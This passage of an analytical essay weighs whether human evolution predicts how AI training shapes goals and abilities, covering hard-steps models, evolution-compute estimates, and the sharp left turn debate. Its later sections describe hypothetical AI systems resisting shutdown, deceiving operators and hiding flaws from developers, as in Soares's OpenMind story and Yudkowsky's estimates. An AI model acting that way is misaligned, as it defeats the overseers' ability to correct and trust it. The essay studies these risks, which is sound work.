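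share finished by t_e = (t_e / t_0)^n

The difficulties of the individual steps cancel out, which is why hard locks all look alike. The same formula also applies to cancer, where several rare mutations have to occur before a tumour develops. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) mentions that this model appeared in 1953 and that researchers have since confirmed the power law for cancer.

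Estimates of how long the Earth will remain habitable have shortened since Carter wrote. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and Hanson's calculation uses a figure of 1.1 billion years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which makes t_e/t_0 about 0.8.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
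| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Seven hard steps would make Earth only somewhat early, while a hundred would make it absurdly early. We can therefore set aside the idea that human intelligence emerged through hundreds of separate lucky events spread over the history of life. Ordinary evolution must have been enough to get from one of the few hard steps to the next.

Under the model, a cluster of hard steps near the end is also unlikely. If the arrival of humans was the last of seven hard steps, the other six should be scattered roughly at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our line separated from the chimpanzees' is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude that there was very probably at most one hard step in that period.

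A single hard step would be enough to undermine premise 2, because the formula limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 fits the timing as well as a step with odds of one in ten.

The implications for AI therefore depend on when the hard steps occurred. If the origin of the genetic code was a fluke, that doesn't make AI harder to build, because engineers don't need a genetic code. Shulman makes the same point about multicellular life, since AI developers already have computers. A fluke somewhere between apes and humans would be much more worrying, because engineers might have to reproduce it. Carter's first two candidates for hard steps were one of each kind, the genetic code and what he called the final breakthrough in cerebral development.

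### Oxygen instead of luck

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no reason why it should have arrived so late. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that it arrived late because the Earth was unfit for animals like us for most of its history. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably provide that until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through the Earth's history so far. Open fires need even more, about 88% of today's level. On this account, each major step happened reasonably soon after conditions allowed it, and no step had to be improbable.

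Mills and colleagues suggest that some of the proposed hard steps, which each seem to have happened only once, happened several times but left only one line of survivors. Their best example involves the chloroplasts of plants and algae, which descend from a bacterium that another cell captured more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated this capture as unique until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had independently made a similar one some 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If these species had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that such a capture had happened twice.

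In other cases, the first lineage to succeed may have kept later ones out by occupying the niche or changing the environment. Early life, for example, eventually filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Humans might also have kept other lineages out. Mills and colleagues note that abilities such as tool use, problem-solving and the transmission of learned behaviour appear in other lineages, and suggest that human-like intelligence might have evolved more than once among our relatives before one species displaced the rest.

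They don't claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, and they acknowledge that the usual candidates for hard steps fit it quite well, since those candidates are spread fairly evenly through time.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the model but accepts that the planet caused delays. He adds a waiting period after some steps, during which the next step can't happen. If the habitable period is t_h and the delays add up to Δ, the average date of the last of *n* steps is

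average date of last step = (n × t_h + Δ) / (n + 1)

With no delays and a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, four hard steps best fit when humans arrived. With delays of 1.5 billion years, two steps give an average arrival time of 4.3 billion years and three give 4.65 billion. Humans arrived between those times, so the best estimate falls to two or three steps. One of these is the arrival of humans. For the others, Watson suggests oxygen-producing photosynthesis and, less confidently, the origin of complex cells.

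He keeps humans on the list because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. This part of the disagreement matters most for AI. Low oxygen can explain the long wait before animals, but not the wait after about 400 million years ago, when the air already had enough oxygen for people to breathe and make fires. The wait from then until humans was more than sixty times as long as the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Mills and colleagues mention several other environmental changes that might explain it, but their detailed evidence is about oxygen.

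Watson also proposes testing the hard-steps model by looking for planets whose atmospheres contain both oxygen and methane, a mixture that is hard to maintain without life. Finding such planets would count heavily against the model. But it would mainly show that photosynthesis evolves easily, since a planet could have air like ours without any life more intelligent than algae.

Under SSA, then, premise 2 has moderate support for evolution from the first nervous systems to animals like crows, and rather little for evolution after that. Shulman and Bostrom similarly describe the SSA evidence as mixed and perhaps moderately favourable.

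### What evolution would cost to run

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also needs an estimate of the computing power required. Shulman and Bostrom base theirs on the number of neurons, reasoning that testing a candidate brain means running it. They assume 10^19 insects are alive at any one time, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly (about 10^5), and multiply the total by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes anywhere from a few operations a second for very abstract models to about ten billion for very detailed ones. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run the simulation a billion times faster than real time.

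Their result is between 10^31 and 10^44 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where an operation is one addition or multiplication. (Multiplying their stated figures gives a lower end nearer 10^34, but three orders of magnitude make little difference in a range this wide.) The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16 FLOPS.

Natural selection was a wasteful way to produce intelligence, though, and engineers could avoid much of the waste. Much of the selection pressure went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that a better-designed search might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and that they have no good way to tell which. That range is too wide for the calculation to show whether the project is feasible.

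Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a similar estimate in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She forecast when people could afford to train an AI that would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For the "evolution anchor", one of several estimates she based on biology, she assumed that the typical ancestral nervous system was about as powerful as a nematode worm's. She then added up the computing that all such creatures did over roughly a billion years and got about 10^41 operations. She gave a 10% weight to the hypothesis that training such an AI with the methods of 2020 would take about that much computing.

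Yudkowsky criticized this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and evolution use computation differently from AI programs, so he saw no reason to expect the amounts to match. He parodied the approach by reasoning that because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, human-level AI should arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also pointed to Moravec, who compared computers with brains in 1988 and forecast human-level machines for around 2010.

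Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy at the time, replied that he valued the estimates mainly as bounds on when AI might arrive, not as a way to pinpoint the date. Yudkowsky's objection is strong against treating 10^41 as the amount an AI will need, but much weaker against treating it as an amount that should be more than enough.

To compare these figures with modern AI, we have to convert Shulman and Bostrom's rates into totals. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025.

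| | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end | 3 × 10^38 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10^51 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |

Cotra's figure for evolution is about 200 trillion times larger than the one for Grok 4. If a newer model used a hundred times as much computing as Grok 4, Cotra's figure would still be two trillion times larger. Whether or not today's models count as generally intelligent, their developers got them to write working software and prove theorems with far less computing than evolution's estimated total. That supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the biological total is a poor guide to what engineers will need, and it fits Karnofsky's view that the total is a loose upper bound.

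Even as an upper bound, Cotra's figure depends on premise 2, because it covers the history of only one planet, on which intelligence happened to evolve. If only one in a million planets with life evolves intelligence, an engineer who faithfully reran evolution would need about a million attempts, and the expected computation would rise from 10^41 operations to 10^47.

### Would we know about species that stopped wanting children?

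The selection effect also distorts the evidence about goals. Humans kept having children after they became clever enough to avoid it, and some people take this as a sign that natural selection gave them durable goals. Jacob Cannell counts human evolution as a success partly for that reason. He admits in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that if evolving clever brains usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, the species that failed this way would have died out and could not consider the question. But he thinks they should have left ruins, and he knows of none.

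His admission is correct about our ancestors. Every living person comes from an unbroken line of parents, and this would be true whether one intelligent species in two kept reproducing or only one in a million did. Under SSA, with civilisations as the reference class, our ancestry is therefore not evidence for either possibility. Under SIA, it is evidence for more durable goals, because more species would then get as far as we have.

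But the selection effect guarantees only that our ancestors had children, not that we will. If every woman from now on had one child on average, the population would halve with each generation. Starting from eight billion people, it would take about 33 generations, or more than 800 years, to reach one person. About eight billion more people would be born along the way, and all of them could observe that their species was dying out. Since observers can exist in a failing species, the fact that we aren't far into such a decline is informative, but only slightly, because reliable contraception is only two or three generations old. Cannell notes that cruder methods go back at least 5,000 years, which makes for a longer test, though the temptation to avoid having children was weaker.

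The missing ruins are evidence only if we would otherwise expect to find some. Let *k* be the expected number of earlier species on Earth that became technological, died out and left traces that people would have found by now. If such events are independent, the chance of finding no ruins is e^(−k). If *k* is 3, that chance is 5%, so finding none is good evidence against the idea that clever species usually die out. If *k* is 0.01, the chance is 99%, so we learn almost nothing from finding none. The argument therefore works only if intelligence evolves easily enough to have appeared several times on one planet, which is an even stronger claim than premise 2.

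Traces might also be hard to recognise. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2019) asked what an industrial civilisation would leave in the rocks after many millions of years. They concluded that ours will leave a clear mark, but one that resembles the marks of natural events in many respects, and they proposed tests that might tell the two apart. Frank told the University of Rochester that he and Schmidt had seen no evidence of an earlier industrial civilisation. But according to Mills and colleagues, palaeontologists have given the question little or no serious attention. If only one in ten such species left traces that we would have found, an expected three species would give a *k* of 0.3, and the chance of finding no ruins would rise from 5% to 74%.

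The search is easier in the recent past. People have found stone tools that are 3 million years old, so if elephants had made tools during the last ice age, we would probably know. But the recent record contains clever species that died out, including the Neanderthals, who left plenty of tools and bones. Researchers still argue about whether modern humans drove them to extinction, and the bones can't show whether Neanderthals wanted children.

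## What does the human case show about the goals an AI will acquire?

Nobody can ask a Neanderthal what she wanted. Living people are easier to study, and hardly any of them try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness. They want food, sex, status and love, many of them want children, and a great many use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a warning about AI. In the list that Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

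1. Natural selection scored human ancestors very strictly on one simple measure, fitness.
2. The resulting people pursue other things, which usually led to surviving descendants in the conditions their ancestors lived in.
3. When people became clever enough to change their conditions, they went on pursuing the same things, with different results for their fitness.
4. Gradient descent also scores systems on a measure and keeps whatever does well.
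5. So an AI trained hard on some measure will probably want something else, and the difference will show when it meets conditions unlike its training.

Step 4 only helps if there is reason to expect the same result from a different optimizer. Yudkowsky's reason is that a search that works by modifying what already exists will find a sweet tooth long before it finds a desire for fitness, and will keep the sweet tooth because it works well enough. If one ancestral woman eats ripe fruit because it tastes sweet, and another eats the same fruit because she has calculated that the calories will bring her more grandchildren, they raise the same number of children. Selection therefore can't favour the second woman, whose brain would also be much harder to build. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before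 the twentieth century.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares offers thought experiments for readers who suspect that they want fitness after all. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that finds safe places with plenty of food more reliably. The offer also exactly offsets any resulting loss of attractiveness to potential partners. A person who wanted only fitness would accept. Such a person should also be delighted to die and have their atoms rebuilt into something that spreads their genes as effectively as possible. Soares concedes that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness by much, since selection would probably have found it already.

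Evolutionary psychologists have held much the same view for decades. A commenter on Soares's essay credits Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argued in the late 1980s that brains contain separate adaptations for particular problems, such as finding food and choosing mates, rather than a general drive for fitness. Earlier biologists often modelled animals as fitness maximisers, but mostly as a convenient simplification.

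### Ice cream and sucralose

Yudkowsky and Soares made the most widely read version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", they stress how hard goals are to predict. Robin Hanson's paraphrase, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), is that knowing how selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours reproduction would have had trouble predicting ice cream, sucralose or the peacock's tail.

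The book describes three ways an AI's makers can lose control of the result. The training may reward something other than what they think they are asking for. The AI's preferences may then differ from what the training rewards. Once the AI has more power, it may also satisfy those preferences in unexpected ways. Soares illustrated this last problem with junk food on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that a small gap between what our ancestors liked and what was good for them became a large one after people invented Oreos and Doritos.

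How surprising ice cream is depends on what the forecaster knows, though. If you knew only the fitness measure, you might predict that people would have no interest in sucralose, which has practically no calories. If you also knew that people like sugar, and that the tongue responds to the shape of a molecule and not to its calories, you would expect them to like a sweet substance without calories. The example shows that a training measure is a poor guide to goals when you know nothing about the drives that training produced. Developers who could find out which drives their AI had acquired could predict its goals much better.

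Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers have this kind of knowledge. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that today's AIs are acquiring strange impulses, a bit like a squirrel's instincts. They think AI developers play the role of natural selection, not that of an engineer designing a machine from first principles.

Several reviewers were unconvinced. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the case for expecting serious misalignment no matter how an AI is trained "barely justified". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains more generally that the book uses examples that don't quite make sense and premises it doesn't fully explain. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), is the most detailed attack on the use of evolution.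 They published it on the blog of their AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer.

Barnett and colleagues object that the chapter contains almost no experimental results and relies on fiction, including a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and a longer series of stories about an imaginary AI company. They add that a theory which makes predictions only about superintelligent AIs can't be tested before those AIs exist. That complaint is fair when applied to the forecast of catastrophe, but weaker against the guess about squirrel-like impulses, because researchers can look for those in existing models. Their other main objection, that gradient descent is too unlike natural selection for the comparison to work, resembles Pope's and is best considered with his.

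### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala disputes step 1. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he imagines breeding moths for pale wings. The moths start with 120 copies of a gene for light wings and 80 copies of a gene for dark wings. The breeder lets the paler moths reproduce, and the light gene leaves 45 copies for each original copy, while the dark gene leaves 32.5. These numbers are the genes' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favoured light wings. But it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing the moths for fitness, because the gene for whichever colour he favoured would have had the higher fitness.

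The traits that natural selection favours also keep changing. Dark peppered moths became common in sooty English cities and rare again when the air cleared. Some bacteria evolve a poison together with its antidote. Once every surviving neighbour has the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so bacteria that don't make it take over. The antidote then becomes a waste too, and once it has disappeared, making the poison is an advantage again. Sotala concludes that selection shaped humans to have many particular desires, such as having sex, having children and looking after them, and that people still have those desires. An AI trained steadily on one thing might keep to it even better than people have kept to those desires.

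A commenter replied that the breeder chose a colour first, which made the pale moths fitter, whereas nobody chose a colour for the wild moths. Birds ate the moths they could see, so one colour spread in dirty cities and another in clean ones, in both cases because it helped moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction stayed constant, and they explain why the favoured colour changed. This seems right, and it makes step 1 a reasonable shorthand. The commenter was still willing to give up the shorthand, because the argument only needs drives that used to have one result and now have another.

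Sotala argues more successfully against the popular version of step 3, in which people wanted sex, sex led to children, and contraception broke the link. Wanting sex was never enough to leave descendants, because a baby dies unless someone wants to keep it alive. Foragers also limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. Foragers generally raised fewer children than their farming neighbours, for whom children were useful workers. On this view, people have always weighed children against other things, and still do. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 78% of the people polled had children or wanted them, leaving 22% who neither had nor wanted any.

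However, as another commenter pointed out, infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through a pregnancy, which takes a great deal of energy and can kill her. Modern contraception removed most of that burden, so people who weigh children against other things, as their ancestors did, can now end up with very different numbers of children. Sotala seems to be right that the desires are old, and Yudkowsky seems to be right that their effect on fitness has changed.

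### Eight billion people, two births each

Humans have done extremely well by population. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell estimates that we score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. There are at most about 300,000 wild chimpanzees. He thinks critics who point to condoms are criticizing one detail of a design that works. Selection gave people several overlapping drives, so any one of them can fail in many people while the species thrives.

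A textbook example in Sotala's essay is awkward for Cannell. In a field of fruiting bushes, a bush that evolves a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water. The genes for trunks spread until the field is full of trees, which produce less fruit than the bushes did because they shade one another and growing trunks takes resources. Selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, even when this makes the whole population less fertile. A large population is therefore not quite what selection favours, and most people who could easily increase their genes' share don't try to.

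Cannell answers that the exact measure doesn't matter, because a catastrophe with AI would be like a score of zero, and humans don't score zero on any reasonable measure. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human evolution ended in disaster. It is weaker as an argument about goals, because a big population may result more from farming and medicine than from anyone's wish for descendants.

Katja Grace reaches a similar verdict without relying on population size. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023), she grants that people may not spread their genes especially well, but she defines natural selection broadly, as favouring whatever tends to go on existing. She argues that humanity has a decent chance of spreading to other stars and lasting for an extremely long time, even though its drives suited the world of 200,000 BC. Since very few kinds of thing could do that, she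 finds the match between humanity and what natural selection favours surprisingly good.

Commenters made two strong objections. One is that selection among individuals doesn't reward the survival of the group, and genes can spread even while driving a species to extinction. The other is that survival is useful for almost any goal. People who wanted only music would still have to stay alive to hear it. So if humanity does spread to the stars, that would be weak evidence that selection gave people a goal resembling what it selected for. It wouldn't reassure AI developers either, since an AI with the wrong goals would also have reason to survive.

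Current birth rates don't easily settle the matter for either side. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that the average woman would have about 2.25 children, down from about five in the mid-1960s. That is still above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady, but more than half of all countries are below that level. The world's population was 8.2 billion and still growing, partly because so many people were young, and the UN expected it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

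Our ancestors also averaged about two surviving children per woman. If five million people were alive when farming began, reaching 8.2 billion in 480 generations took growth of about 1.5% per generation, or 2.03 surviving children per woman. No species can average much more than two for long. Earlier families often lost several children. Many couples today could feed ten but choose to have one or two, and that choice is the evidence that people don't pursue fitness.

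Yudkowsky and Soares collect examples of such opportunities in *A lot of people want kids*, part of their book's supplement. People compete to get into famous universities, but sperm banks have to pay donors. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to all illness. They expect parents would hesitate and then accept, which would end the family's genetic line. On their account, the gap between what people want and what spreads genes is recent, and further inventions will widen it.

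The wish for genetic children may be underrated. Couples who have trouble conceiving often go through expensive, unpleasant fertility treatment before they consider adoption, so some technology has helped people pass on their genes. It is hard to know how many of these couples would still care about DNA itself if a child could look like them and take after them without sharing it.

Selection might also close the gap. If 1% of people belong to a group whose women have four surviving children each, while everyone else averages 1.6, the group will make up half the population after five generations, or about 125 years, provided that all its children stay and live the same way. If half of each generation instead leaves and adopts the majority's habits, the group only replaces itself, and its share levels off at one sixth. So selection can correct low birth rates quickly when whatever leads the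 group to have more children passes reliably from parents to children, but it might never correct them if many of those children keep adopting the majority's habits.

### One genome, two upbringings

Pope's objection would hold even if everyone agreed that people had abandoned fitness. Yudkowsky's argument treats humans as a system trained in one environment and then used in another. Pope replies that no human brain went through this. A child born 50,000 years ago grew up among hunters and learned to love honey, while a child born today, with nearly the same innate drives, grows up near a supermarket and learns to love ice cream. In machine-learning terms, they are two training runs with the same reward system and different data, so it is unsurprising that their tastes differ.

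The usual fear about AI is that a network will behave well at first and then, without further training, behave badly in a new setting. Two networks trained separately on different data will usually differ more than one network does between two settings. Anyone who treats ancestral and modern humans as a single trained system will therefore expect AIs to be less stable than they are. Barnett and colleagues likewise think that gradient descent, which adjusts the network itself, is more like a brain's learning than like selection on genomes.

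Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent and selection differ in this way. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suspect that the difference affects whether AIs will share certain features that evolved in animals. If so, it could also affect the comparison with contraception. Doomimir, the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, doesn't answer Pope, because he asserts without argument that the differences don't affect the lessons he draws.

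One possible answer is that selection trained the genome, which is a single trained thing now operating in a new environment. This is true, but it helps the comparison with AI only if developers do something similar, such as training a system that will form most of its values after release. That description might fit a system that learns a great deal after release, but it fits a network whose weights stay fixed after training much less well.

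A better answer accepts Pope's comparison between AI training and the learning a brain does in a single lifetime. Under this comparison, the brain's reward signals correspond to the training score. Some addicts may come close to wanting those signals themselves, but most parents would refuse a drug that made them feel their children were thriving while the children went hungry. They want their children to thrive, even though reward signals helped teach them to want it. So even if Pope's comparison is right, training on a measure need not produce a desire for that measure.

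This result is more reassuring than Yudkowsky's, because the parents want roughly what anyone would hope they'd want. Barnett and colleagues are optimistic for the same reason. They write that a child brought up in a culture where everyone thinks lending at interest is wrong will reliably come to think so too. Medieval Europe was such a culture, and its merchants learned the rule, but some evaded it by hiding the interest in the exchange rate between two currencies.

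If parents punish every lie they detect, their child may become honest or may become a better liar, and the two can look the same at home for years. Yudkowsky argues that training doesn't correct wrong goals that still score well. This applies to a brain learning over one lifetime as well as to a species evolving, so Pope's objection doesn't refute it. Pope advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions, but admits that this isn't easy to avoid. It is hardest when the trainer can't recognise the bad action.

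Pope's objection does remove much of the support that contraception seemed to give. If a lifetime is the better comparison, the relevant evidence is how often upbringing fails to produce the intended values. Often it works well enough, and nobody would describe the usual result as near-total failure, which is how Pope himself describes the match between human values and fitness. (There are other candidates for the right comparison, including *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*.)

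### From a different goal to a dangerous one

In a comment under his essay, Sotala separates two conclusions that people draw from human evolution. He accepts that a trained system may not behave as its trainers intended when conditions change enough. He rejects the stronger conclusion that its behavior will by default diverge enough to cause a catastrophe.

One example is enough to support the weak conclusion, and humans provide it. To conclude that AI training will produce goals dangerous to the trainers, one also has to believe the following:

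1. The mismatch is the normal result of AI training, and not just a possible one.
2. Developers will fail to find and correct it in time.
3. It will grow as the AI gains new options.
4. The AI's goals, pursued to the full, will leave little of what people value.
5. The AI will be powerful enough to get its way.

The first premise depends on how closely AI training resembles natural selection, so Pope's objection applies to it. The human case provides almost no evidence about the second. Natural selection has no foresight and couldn't examine a brain, notice an unwanted desire and try again, whereas developers can test a model and retrain it. Barnett and colleagues expect testing and correction to work for AI as they did for cars and planes, because AIs will pass through many stages between harmless and overwhelming. Yudkowsky's reply has little to do with evolution. He thinks some problems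 will first appear in systems already too dangerous to correct, and that a clever enough AI will hide them.

People's behaviour since the invention of contraception gives the third premise some support. One commenter on Sotala's essay argues for judging an optimizer by its net effect, with a formula that amounts to

gain = distance moved × cosine of the angle between what you want and what the system wants

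If the angle between a system's goal and yours is 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5, so a system that moves the world ten times as far as you could would still move it five times as far toward your goal. This is reassuring as long as the angle stays the same. Soares expects it to widen, because the best way to satisfy one goal usually lies at an extreme, where it may be useless for a similar goal. For example, sweet fruit is often healthy, but the sweetest substance a chemist can make isn't food.

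The comparison with humans is hardest to apply to the fourth premise. Soares argues that if an AI cared about goodness the way people care about fitness, it would invent the equivalent of condoms and satisfy its own desires without producing anything good. But natural selection has no interests that condoms could damage, so the human case is not an example of a trainer coming to harm. Yudkowsky argues for the danger separately, on the grounds that an AI indifferent to people could use the matter they're made of for something else. The fifth premise is about how capable AI will become, and people's reasons for using contraception have no bearing on it.

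Each added premise lowers confidence in the conclusion somewhat. Someone who is certain of the weak conclusion, and gives each of the five added premises a probability of 80% if the earlier ones are true, should give the strong conclusion a probability of 33%. With 95% for each, the answer is 77%. Reading more about human evolution could reasonably change the first and third of those five probabilities, but the other three have to come from evidence about AI and the people who build it.

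## Does the human case predict a sudden jump in AI ability?

Developers are more likely to find and correct a wrong goal if their AIs improve gradually, because they can test each system before they build a much more capable one. Soares and Yudkowsky take the human case as a warning that developers may not get this chance. In their view, human abilities grew from surviving on the savanna to reaching the Moon in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and people's desires diverged from what increases genetic fitness in the same period.

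### Late and all at once

Soares illustrates the sharp left turn with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and other simulated worlds. The systems pursue whatever goal the operators describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, and they answer moral questions as well as any others. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes good at things far outside its training. It keeps the good thinking habits OpenMind taught it, such as not convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. But it starts to avoid being shut down, and deceives the operators when that is useful.

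Soares expects this because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, just as sharing out apples and sharing out coins teach the same arithmetic. A system trained on enough tasks is therefore likely to develop general ability, whatever the tasks are. But general ability is useful for almost any goal, so acquiring it doesn't push a system towards the goals its makers intended. It may even push the system away from some of them, since a clever system can work out that it will achieve less of almost anything if someone switches it off. None of this requires an AI to redesign itself. Soares points out that people far surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

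In the list he wrote for MIRI, Yudkowsky also notes that human alignment with fitness broke long after people began to farm, when contraception arrived together with a lot of other technology, people started to reflect on themselves more, and culture came to shape them more strongly. He concludes that if AI follows the same pattern, a system will look aligned for most of its development, and then many things will go wrong at about the same time.

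He also makes a rough guess at how many problems developers would miss by testing weaker systems. One problem they can expect is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive them, which takes a fairly capable AI. If we know nothing else about the order in which problems will appear, we might guess that this one comes in the middle. About half of the problems would then first appear in systems that may already be hiding things from their developers.

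The human case provides little evidence of how long an AI's jump would take in days or months. Farming began 12,000 years ago, and that period is 0.2% of the 6 million years since our line separated from the chimpanzees'. The same fraction of a hundred-day training run is about five hours. But 12,000 years was also 480 generations, which gave people plenty of time to notice what was happening. Someone who expects an AI to jump within hours has to explain why the comparison should be scaled to training time.

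### Two updates a second

Pope accepts that human abilities jumped but thinks culture caused the jump, by saving part of the learning that is otherwise lost at death.

He estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives in the culture, that leaves about 120,000 updates for each step of selection. Pope therefore concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. He thinks this estimate is conservative, because a brain update probably accumulates information better than a step of selection does.

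The argument would hold even if the fraction that survives were much smaller. At one part in 10 million, there would still be 120 cultural updates for each step of selection. But the two kinds of step may not be comparable, because much of what a brain learns in a second is trivial, and a step of selection depends on the lives and deaths of a whole population. The calculation makes it plausible that culture was much faster than selection, but the figure of 100,000 shouldn't be taken very seriously.

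On this account, brains improved smoothly, but the improvement made little difference until people could build on what their parents knew. Then a huge amount of learning that had previously been lost began to accumulate.

Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing into one large model rather than millions of small ones that they soon delete. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each one also uses far more computing than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest. Recovering everything that went into them would be a modest gain, far smaller than the one humans got from culture.

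Researchers have tried training methods in which an outer loop searches for a good inner learner. One of them, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more compute in the inner loop than in the outer one. Researchers later removed almost all of the inner loop's compute and got about the same performance. Pope therefore doubts that anyone will build a system in which the inner learner gets a billion times more compute than the process that shapes it.

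He does think AI could improve very fast for other reasons. AIs might contribute to AI research, and progress would speed up sharply around the time they contributed more than people did. They might also gather their own training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance, because developers can already experiment with weaker versions of both.

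### When a known cause replaces the analogy

Pope concludes from this that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting how fast AI will improve, even as an illustration.

He explains the principle with a story about cars. Engineers who want to build a reliable car hear that the cars of an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes exploded. They investigate and discover that insane space clowns ran the company and used landmines as hubcaps. The engineers don't need to worry that cars in general tend to explode, and can simply avoid using landmines.

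Real engineers do reason this way. The airship *Hindenburg* burned in 1937 while filled with hydrogen, and someone building an airship filled with helium, which doesn't burn, can ignore that fire. Knowing why the *Hindenburg* was lost removes one reason to fear for the new airship but leaves any others in place. The US Navy's *Akron* was filled with helium, and it crashed in a storm in 1933, killing 73 people.

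By the same principle, if something that doesn't apply to AI fully explains the jump in human ability, that jump is no evidence for a jump in AI. This doesn't show that AI will improve gradually, and Pope doesn't claim that it does.

Pope's essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest on views about AI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the principle as far too strong in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argues that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady improvement to reach its present level, and people consciously pursued their genetic fitness, it would be crazy not to expect something different from AI. The history we actually observe must therefore count as evidence too.

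In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope puts the disagreement in terms of probabilities. Soares thinks some general feature of optimization causes sudden jumps. He would say the human jump was almost certain if such a feature exists and very unlikely if it doesn't, so the jump is strong evidence for it. Pope thinks culture was enough to cause the jump, so it was almost certain either way and isn't evidence for such a feature.

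Most readers will be somewhere in between. Suppose someone initially gives the general feature a 30% chance, and thinks it would certainly have made humans jump. Without it, humans would still have jumped if causes that AI development lacks were sufficient, and would otherwise have had only a 5% chance of doing so. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| Confidence that causes absent from AI were sufficient | Probability of the general feature after seeing the human jump |
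|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 30% |

Pope's principle is exactly right only in the bottom row, but it is nearly right at 90%. At 50%, the human case still matters quite a lot.

We can use the same mathematics to work out how much Mowshowitz's thought experiment proves. Your present estimate must equal the average of the estimates you would reach after each possible observation, weighted by how likely you thought each observation was. Suppose Pope had thought gradual human progress only 1% likely, and that seeing it would have lowered his probability for the general feature from 30% to 10%. Seeing the jump should then raise that probability to 30.2%. So Mowshowitz is right that the evidence isn't zero, but if Pope is right about the cause, he can reasonably reply that it's too small to matter.

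Mowshowitz also thinks engineers could learn from EVO-Inc. He argues that if a company that used landmines as hubcaps had led the car market until recently, we should worry about whether companies in general notice obvious dangers. Pope answers that this changes the comparison by putting programmers in evolution's place, and that programmers choose a training method for reasons that have almost nothing in common with how evolution "chose" one. Pope seems right. People can overlook dangers, which is a good reason for concern, but the evidence for this comes from human behavior rather than from evolution.

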